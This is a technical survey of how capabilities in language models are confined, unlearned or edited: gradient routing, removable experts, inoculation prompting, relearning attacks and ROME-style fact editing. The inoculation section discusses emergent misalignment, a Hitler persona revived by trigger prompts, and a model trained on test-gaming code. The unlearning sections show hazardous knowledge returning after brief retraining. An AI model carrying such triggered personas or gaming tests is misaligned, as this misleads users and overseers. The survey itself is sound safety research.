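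Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design on models with up to 5 billion weights. They added four small MLP modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on or off gave about the same results as training separate models on filtered data, but took one training run instead of five.

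With labels on only half of the data, Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Much of a model's progress on any specialised text comes from learning general language, which is why the figure is as high as 60% even for removed subjects. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to absorption, although they didn't test this directly. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

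### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All of these methods require training a model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the idea to models that have already learned the unwanted material. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

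Jin and colleagues first counted how often each expert was active on hazardous and on ordinary text. In every layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest difference and scaled down the originals. In further training, hazardous text updated only the copies, while ordinary text updated only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Two extra loss terms trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text elsewhere. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

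With the new experts in place, Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. Deleting the experts lowered the score to 62.9%, and RMU lowered it further to 32.4%. Putting the experts back then raised it to 80.8%. The experts therefore held enough to restore most of the knowledge, but other parts of the model also held some of it.

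Further training on ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out, brought some of it back:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology score before further training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the experts put back during further training and deleted again afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

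The last row is Jin and colleagues' main result, and it applies when a developer finishes all the training before releasing the model. The third row, where the score rises to 63.0%, is closer to what happens when someone downloads the released model and trains it further. This is still much better than RMU alone, but the protection is considerably weaker than in the last row.

Removing the hazardous knowledge also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic subjects from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decrease. The knowledge needed for legitimate biology overlaps with the hazardous knowledge, so the removal damaged it too.

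### Inoculation prompting

Masks can separate different examples or tokens, but they don't help when every example contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits and uses them on other questions. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

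Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary question but 0.9 after the instruction. The instruction then shrinks the gradient from 0.99 to 0.1, so training pushes the model less toward speaking Spanish everywhere. This resembles absorption, except that a piece of text, rather than a block of weights, accounts for the example.

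To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) further supports this explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of an unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a model that learned from programs written only to pass the visible tests. No instruction made it cheat before training, but some still worked as inoculations, which the explanation doesn't easily account for. Wording also mattered. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much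 better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

A more practical use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it harmful in unrelated situations. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but almost never gave harmful answers to other questions.

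The trait is still in the weights, however, and other instructions can bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used training data that made GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate was close to zero without that instruction and nearly 100% with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers. After a different inoculation, a much narrower range of prompts brought it back, so the size of the problem depends on the wording of the inoculation.

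Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in some models but didn't remove it. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, probably on the models' own answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

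Another approach uses a trigger that users are unlikely to write by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a model on documents explaining that AIs misbehave only when this token is present. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the instructions. Without the token, a model with 120 billion weights gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had never seen the documents. But instructions resembling those used in training still brought back some of the misbehaviour, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

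### Procedures don't come with labels

Gradient routing can confine a topic to a chosen block of the network because people, or a classifier, can recognise and label texts about it. A procedure that a model uses across many topics has no such label. Addition, for example, occurs in recipes, invoices, physics problems and computer code, and most of those texts are mainly about something else. Labelling single tokens would be more precise, and Wang and Murfet's measurements picked out the tokens that depend on induction. But a token's gradient reflects everything that would help to predict it, so the chosen block would also learn about the surrounding words.

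A procedure is also harder to remove cleanly when it shares steps with other computations. The first step of the induction circuit records which token came before each position, which is useful for many other computations. If this step is stored in the forget-weights, deleting them may damage those computations too. If it is stored elsewhere, half of the circuit survives, and the model may be able to relearn the rest quickly. Selective gradient masking also runs harmless examples without the forget-weights, so if those examples need the procedure, training has to build a separate copy of it in the other weights.

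Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours in a small simulated world. They trained an agent to reach either a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid, and routed the updates for each to a separate expert. The training process could observe which square the agent reached in only some episodes. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when it was observed and to seek nearby ones when it wasn't. With routing, an agent using only the diamond expert headed for diamonds even when it wasn't observed. With 5% of episodes observed, routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. However, the labels described the agent's goal, not its procedure, and each expert presumably had to learn separately how to move around the grid.

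Even with perfect labels, routing does not determine which algorithm training produces. Roland and colleagues point out that their method does not constrain how a module represents what it learns. If someone routed the parenthesis task to a chosen block, they would know where to find the solution, but it could still be either Equal-Count or Nested.

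## Removing a capability after it has been learned

Gradient routing works best when developers know before training what they may want to delete. Often they find out only afterwards, when the capability is spread through weights that other capabilities also depend on. Unlearning methods are meant to remove a capability that a model already has.

### Three goals with one name

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for several goals, and a method can reach one without reaching the others:

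1. The model doesn't show the capability. It fails the usual tests, perhaps only because it refuses to answer.
2. The model can't easily regain the capability. Bringing it back takes a lot of further training.
3. The model no longer contains the computation. No circuit in its weights carries it out, not even one whose result never reaches the output.

A model that computes 7 × 8 internally but doesn't output 56 has only hidden its ability to multiply. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that many benchmarks can't distinguish hiding an ability from losing it, because they count any failure on a chosen set of questions as forgetting.

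Some researchers would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a stricter standard. If D is the training data and F is the part to forget, the unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Such a model may keep a capability that can also be learned from the remaining data, but it must lose any capability that came only from F, even a useful one.

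### How unlearning methods change the weights

Most methods use two sets of examples: a forget set that shows the unwanted capability and a retain set that shows what the model should keep. The simplest approach raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this gradient difference. It minimises

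L(w) = L_retain(w) − L_forget(w).

The loss on a token with probability p is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then used gradient difference to remove the Korean. Its loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35.1. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens rather than just lacking knowledge of Korean.

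Maximum-entropy unlearning avoids this by pushing the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing. In the same experiment, it left the loss on Korean at 12.4. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead weakens the push as it takes effect. For a forget example x, its loss is

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r), with r = π(x)/π₀(x),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the current one, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start and falls to zero as x becomes much less probable than it was.

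RMU, which the masking experiments used for comparison, is short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. This method from 2024 disrupts the model's internal vectors by minimising

Σ_forget ‖h − c·u‖² + α Σ_retain ‖h − h₀‖².

Here h is the vector at a token position in some middle layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first sum pushes the vectors for every forget example towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps all other vectors close to their original values. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a version that changes only the MLP weights in that layer and the two layers before it. Every later layer keeps its original weights, including any weights that turned the forget examples' original vectors into answers.

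### The relearning test

To find out whether a method removed a capability or only suppressed it, researchers train the model a little further on related data and measure how fast the capability returns. For facts, they can split the facts to be removed into two largely unrelated sets, make the model unlearn both, then retrain it on one and test it on the other. Retraining on some facts shouldn't teach the model unrelated ones, so an improvement on the second set suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

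Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the remaining 20%. One forget set covered hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which they measured with multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Cybersecurity score after unlearning | Score after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
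|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| The same, with minor-component unlearning | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU lowered the score to near chance, but brief retraining restored it almost completely. MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of MLP blocks as different as possible from the originals, did no better on its own. Adding CIR, which removes widely shared directions from each gradient step, made it much more robust.

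Xiao and colleagues explain the easy recovery by where unlearning makes its changes. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal vectors, and unlearning mainly moves the vectors along those. In a simplified analysis, T steps of relearning reverse a share of the change along direction k of about

1 − exp(−aσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2% along the second. Minor-component unlearning therefore leaves the high-variance directions out of the loss. It worked well together with CIR, but adding it to plain RMU only lowered the score after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%.

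*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an edit suppressed a secret that a small model had memorised. One to three training steps on the secret brought it back, regardless of which of four sets of weights the edit had changed. Even before this retraining, a simple classifier could still detect the memorised text perfectly from the model's internal values.

A relearning test can also make a bad unlearning method look good. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered. A version that unlearning barely changed recovers little because it lost little, and one that unlearning badly damaged may recover little because it can hardly do anything. Relearning scores therefore need to be read alongside the scores before relearning and the model's performance on other subjects.

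### Training a fresh copy

Even near-perfect suppression can fail the relearning test. Lee and colleagues trained one model on all four arithmetic operations and another, the oracle, only on addition and subtraction. They then trained the first to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on all kinds of problems, including multiplication and division, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on multiplication and division, the copying model learned them much faster than the oracle, so its weights must have kept something useful that its outputs didn't show.

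By contrast, a network that started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs then learned multiplication and division about as slowly as the oracle did.

Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation. The student network minimises

Σ_y p_T(y) log[p_T(y)/p_S(y)],

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token y. A multiplication circuit that has no effect on the teacher's outputs has no effect on this loss either, so nothing pushes the student to build one. An old model that copies the same outputs starts with the circuit, and it can match the teacher simply by blocking the result.

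Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students relearned the removed capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were weaker for arithmetic after RMU, which had removed the unwanted operations less completely and damaged the others more.

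The student needed as many training steps as the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of starting again:

w_new = (1 − α)w_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation. On their small models, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

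Lee and colleagues have not shown the same result on a larger model. With α = 0.25, Gemma-2-2B resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, which had worked on the small models, the score fell to 25%, the level of guessing. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training, which they think is why the model didn't recover.

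### Compared with never learning it

Methods for removing a capability are usually compared with leaving the relevant data out of training from the start. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual medical tokens during training. Their model with 1.8 billion weights was then as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

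But a model that has never been trained on a subject may still learn it quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained 1-billion-weight models and then counted how many tokens of medical articles each needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting such text.

| Original training | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Medical documents left out | 0.10 million |
| Medical documents left out, then RMU | 0.15 million |
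| Medical tokens hidden | 0.23 million |
| Medical documents left out, with occasional gradient ascent on some of them | 2.09 million |

The model in the last row took one step to raise its loss on the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. It needed 20 times as many medical tokens as the filtered model, and its predictions on general text were little worse. The filtered model probably learned so quickly because it already knew general English and some biology. A model that lacks a capability may therefore still learn it quickly, and training can make a model more resistant to learning it than one that never saw the data. The advantage was smaller on medical questions. After longer training on medical articles, the model did no worse on these questions than the one trained with hidden tokens.

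### Deleting multiplication while keeping addition

Most of these experiments removed facts, subjects or languages. Few studies have tried to remove a procedure. The clearest example is the arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues, which used a model with 300 million weights trained on a mix of equations, word problems and English text. They measured the model's accuracy before and after unlearning.

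| Method | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

All three methods damaged the operations they were supposed to keep. The results were also sensitive to the settings. Gradient difference left multiplication and division at 83% when the step size was slightly smaller, and reduced addition and subtraction to 18% when it was two and a half times as large.

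This experiment may not have removed a procedure. The multiplication problems used numbers from 1 to 20, which allow only 400 pairs, so the model could have memorised the products as separate facts. Long multiplication would be a better test, because no model can memorise all the answers. To multiply 47 by 6 on paper, you calculate 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4, then calculate 4 × 6 = 24 and add the 4 to get 282. If a network worked this way, the cleanest deletion would remove the products of single digits and leave the carrying and adding intact. The usual losses don't specify this, because they depend only on the final answer, which is wrong whichever step breaks.

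Some procedures may also resemble memorised facts in how a model uses its weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorted the components of a model's weights by how sharply the loss rises when they change. Components that have a large effect on average tend to serve many inputs, while the others may matter for only a few, such as memorised passages. The model's use of these components in arithmetic was closer to its use of them in reciting memorised text, while its use of them in logical reasoning was further from it. A method designed to erase memorised text might therefore damage arithmetic too.

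Two other studies removed broader skills:

- Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, targeted mathematics, Python coding and individual languages. Their best method records the range of MLP neuron activity that a skill usually produces. When a new question falls in that range, it replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid." Performance on the skill usually fell by over 80%, and on everything else by less than 10%. But the weights don't change, so the computation is still there.
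- *Reveal and Release* (2025) tried to remove coding while keeping mathematics, using the model's own programs as the forget set. The share of coding problems it solved on a strict test fell from 57% to zero. This shows that the model stopped producing working programs, but not whether it lost the steps needed to design one.

Methods built to remove facts may not work for procedures. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), for example, represents what to forget as simple statements linking two things, and acknowledges that these may not capture procedures. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing whether a skill survives on new problems, not just on the examples to be forgotten. For multiplication, the new problems could include calculating areas or prices, or converting units.

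### Parts that seem to take over

Another way to remove a circuit is to find its parts and delete them. However, deleting an important part often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If the score falls by only 0.2 after the head is deleted, other parts have made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was deleted, another increased its effect.

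This looks as if the network had spare parts that switch on when needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation. Some parts oppose the deleted one all the time, and they stop when there is nothing left to oppose. The contribution of such a part is

E(λ) = b + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal from the important part (1 is normal and 0 means the signal is gone), b is what the other part contributes without that signal, and γ is a fixed number. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose the head in the example has a counterweight with b = 0 and γ = −0.3. Together they normally add 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the score. Deleting the head also brings the counterweight's contribution to zero, so the score falls by 0.2, although no part has taken over the head's work. Deleting only the counterweight would raise the score by 0.3.

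Ahmad and colleagues varied λ in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights while the models judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 fitted the formula, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose components connected to words about truth, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The model's weights also predicted fairly well how strongly a component would respond, but not in which direction.

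This makes apparent backups easier to find before deleting anything, but deletion may still fail. In each of the four models, one or two neurons carried most of the information about whether a statement was true. Even reversing their signal removed only 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer, and the rest came through other parts of the model.

### Shared steps and other routes

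Wybitul and colleagues tested directly whether shared structure makes removal more damaging. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia articles. To vary how separate biology was from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking for a share of the training that ranged from none to all. They kept the masked weights in place and applied three unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, unlearning did less damage to other subjects in the models with the most separation, by a factor of about four with two of the methods and 1.3 with the third. Differences in the data or the unlearning methods can't explain this result, though masking may have changed the models in other ways too.

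*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a small example closer to a shared step. A network had to compute the sum of two functions, one of x₁ and x₂ and the other of x₂ and x₃. In an ordinary MLP, the same neurons handled x₂ for both functions, so deleting the weights most important for one immediately damaged the other. Layers that multiply pairs of weighted sums kept the two functions separate. How easily a procedure can be removed may therefore depend on choices developers make before training.

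Even after a capability is completely removed, a model can have another way to reach the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that methods for directly deleting a fact often overlook related knowledge from which a model can infer it. A model can also replace a deleted procedure with a different algorithm. If it has lost every multiplication circuit but can still add and write out its steps, it can find 47 × 6 by adding 47 six times. A model that had never learned to multiply could do the same, so the answer 282 wouldn't show that the deletion had failed. Preventing this would mean removing addition or the ability to repeat it, both of which the developer wanted to keep.

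## Editing facts and rewiring small circuits in a trained model

Editing replaces something in a trained model instead of removing it as unlearning does. For example, an edit can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. A single fact is much smaller than a skill, so researchers can change one by calculating new weights for a single layer, but it is harder to get the rest of the model to use the new fact.

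### Writing one fact into one layer

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model stores a fact, using a kind of interchange intervention called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal vectors. The model predicts "Seattle".
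2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector from the first run and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention only 1.6.

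Meng and colleagues therefore treat an MLP as a store of key-value pairs. The neurons' responses, σ(W₁h + b₁), form the key k, and multiplying them by the output matrix W₂ gives the value. To edit a fact, they get the subject's key k\* by averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. They then use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else that it predicts about the subject. Finally, writing W for W₂, they replace it with

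Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\* and changes the values of the ordinary keys as little as possible. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

For example, suppose keys and values have two entries and W leaves every key unchanged. Ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) nine times as often as (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. We want the key (1, 1) to give (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), so the edit must add (2, 0) to its output. The formula adds a matrix with rows (0.2, 1.8) and (0, 0) to W, and the key (1, 1) then gives (3, 1). The edit changes the output much less for the common key (1, 0), which now gives (1.2, 0), than for the rare key (0, 1), which now gives (1.8, 1).

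*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applied ROME to a model the size of GPT-2 Small, first with C and then without it. Without C, the new answer still rose to near the top where it should, but everywhere else it rose seventy times as far as it had with C.

ROME is very good at the narrow task. After its edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions on a standard test. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well, but later tests with chained questions showed that the choice of layer matters a great deal.

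### Facts that a model can state but not use

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of editing a model to change Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model names the new country, but when asked for the capital of the country that Mathews was a citizen of, it may still answer "Washington D.C." The test doesn't allow a chain of thought, so the model has to combine the two facts within a forward pass.

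MQuAKE is a benchmark of questions that each chain two to four facts. On one version, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME answered 86% of the single-fact questions correctly but only 15.5% of the chained ones.

The failure comes from where each step happens. In Yao and colleagues' account, early layers work out the country and store it at the end of the phrase "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of". Middle layers copy it to the last token of the question, and later layers look up the capital there. To test this, they replaced the country at the last token with another. For a question about the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such replacements worked 85% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

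ROME edits one fairly early layer, and the edit takes effect only when the subject's key appears there. In a two-step question, the edited fact may be about the intermediate entity, which the question never names. That entity may emerge only after the edited layer, in which case the model uses the old fact. Editing a late layer instead fails when the edit changes the first step's answer, because the new answer arrives too late for the second lookup.

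He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and asked it questions that require combining two facts.

| Layers edited | Accuracy when the edited fact comes first | Accuracy when it comes second | Neighbouring facts left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
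| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Putting a copy of the fact in each of six layers, rather than in layer 5 alone, raised the average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. But it damaged most neighbouring facts and made the model's text much more repetitive. Part of the gain may not come from reasoning, because when the edited fact comes second, the correct answer is the newly written word, and He and colleagues found that edited models tend to produce that word whatever the question.

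### Training a model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues' method, circuit-aware knowledge editing (CaKE), trains a LoRA on exercises that require the new fact at different points in a chain of reasoning. Suppose the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan. In one exercise, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to identify the person before it can use the fact. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page where the person's country appears, so it has to use the fact first and then look up the page.

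CaKE raised accuracy on the same version of MQuAKE to 57.1% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 24.6% for a LoRA trained on plain statements of the fact. Scores on general tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics barely changed.

However, most of this improvement seems to come from questions whose answer is the newly written word. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated these from 213 questions in which the new fact is only an intermediate step. For example, after an edit saying that gelato comes from Portugal, a model asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin should answer "Lisbon", but models trained with either CaKE or plain fine-tuning answered "Rome". On the 213 questions, CaKE did about as well as fine-tuning on paraphrases of the fact.

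Shi traced the problem to the model's internal vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country where gelato originated", which later layers use to look up the capital. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where this lookup finishes, the vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before editing. This rose to only 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE. The models had learned to output the new country's name, but the vector used to look up the capital had hardly changed.

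Shi replaced this vector with the one the original model produces for the new country in "This is about Portugal". Accuracy then rose from 21–28% to 54–55% for all the other fine-tuning methods, so the second step still worked if it got the right input.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that input. For a phrase d that describes the intermediate entity, it adds the loss

‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

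where h(d) is the edited model's vector at the end of the phrase and e is the original model's vector for the new entity. A similar term keeps the vectors for three other subjects where they were. The method needs no chained questions for training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Similar facts left intact (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, with its original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
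| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 98% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy on the 213 questions. In a model with 14 billion weights, LEGIBLE reached 78%, compared with 42% for CaKE and 61% for the unedited model. When a fact was already stored in the model, rewriting it in this form without changing its content still raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on new questions that used it.

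These are the best results so far, but the side effects are large. The last column covers facts of the same kind about other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. A LEGIBLE edit broke a third of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got right, and more than half of those that Llama-3-8B had got right. In a smaller test, training with 30 other subjects instead of three reduced the damage.

AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that restricts its updates to protect existing knowledge, has almost no such side effects. But its accuracy was only 2–12% when the edited fact came second, compared with 73–94% for LEGIBLE. No method in the comparison both composes facts well with the edited fact in either position and leaves similar facts unchanged.

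### What happens after thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and each new one must preserve all the earlier ones. The two-dimensional example shows why this is difficult. The first edit changed the value of the rare key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (1.8, 1). If we use the same formula to change it back, the key (1, 1) gives (1.2, 1) instead of (3, 1), so repairing the damage undoes most of the first edit.

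*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) distinguishes two problems in long sequences of edits. New edits can overwrite earlier ones, and the accumulated changes can move the weights so far that the whole model stops working. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of both problems in Llama-3-8B. After 2,000 to 20,000 edits, several established methods had lost edits, especially early ones, or produced broken text. *HiEdit*'s own method, which chooses different layers for different facts, still gave correct answers in the examples after 20,000 edits. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the method fails.

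Normalisation can also keep long sequences of edits stable. *More Edits, More Stable* reports that removing normalisation caused immediate collapse, whereas keeping it let early edits make later ones more reliable. With normalisation, the updates stayed limited in size and became nearly perpendicular to one another. Perpendicularity helps because a rank-one update uvᵀ changes the value of a key k by u(v·k), which is zero if v and k are perpendicular.

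It is still easier for a model to keep thousands of separate facts than thousands of facts it can chain together. In the main tests, Shi restored the model after every case. When Shi rewrote 213 known facts together instead of one at a time, accuracy on the new questions fell from 89% to 81%.

### Changing how parts are connected

These methods all change what a model stores or how the model represents it. Changing the connections between its parts is harder because a transformer has no separate weight for each connection. If one attention head writes its output with a matrix A and a later head forms its query with a matrix B, the product BA determines how the first head affects the later head's query. Changing B also changes how the later head responds to every other part of the model.

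*Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) proposes a new architecture in which each head has adjustable connections to all earlier heads, set separately for each token. In its simplest form, the overhead of these connections grows with the square of the number of heads. For existing transformers, researchers have to work with the shared matrices.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, first find the connections that matter for a particular chain of facts. They run the model on the original question and on one with a different subject. Each connection gets a score of roughly

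(x − x′) × average gradient,

where x and x′ are the signals it carries in the two runs, and the gradient measures how strongly the signal affects the loss. They keep the 4,000 to 10,000 connections with the highest scores, depending on the model, and train a LoRA only on the weight matrices at their ends.

In a comparison on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, this method reached 67.7% accuracy on chained questions, compared with 39.3% for training all the matrices, 26.0% for training only the MLPs, and 15.1% for training an equally large random selection, so the choice of connections mattered. Scores on two general tests changed by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. In the larger GPT-J, though, the advantage over CaKE was only three points, 59.3% against 56.3%.

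The method also depends on knowing both facts in the chain beforehand, since Zhao and colleagues use them to find the circuit. Editing a person's citizenship could change the answers to questions about capitals, languages, currencies and many other things, and nobody can list all those questions in advance. The circuits for different questions overlap much more than expected by chance, so it may be possible to reuse them. Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits.

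Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used a similar idea to improve mathematical reasoning in a chain of thought. They compared a model's correct and incorrect solutions to find the token where the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for attention heads and neurons whose output, when doubled, made the better token more likely, and trained only those. Updating 0.17% of the heads and neurons in Gemma-2-9B raised its accuracy on school-level word problems from 80.7% to 88.1%. Its scores on other tests changed by two points or less.

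But selecting which parts to change contributed little to these gains. With the same training examples and no restriction on which parts could change, accuracy was 87.5%, and in two of the four models the unrestricted version did slightly better. A LoRA trained on ordinary solutions also beat the method in two models. The improvement came mainly from finding the token where the reasoning went wrong. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that ordinary training also rewires circuits, adding and deleting connections mostly in the middle layers.

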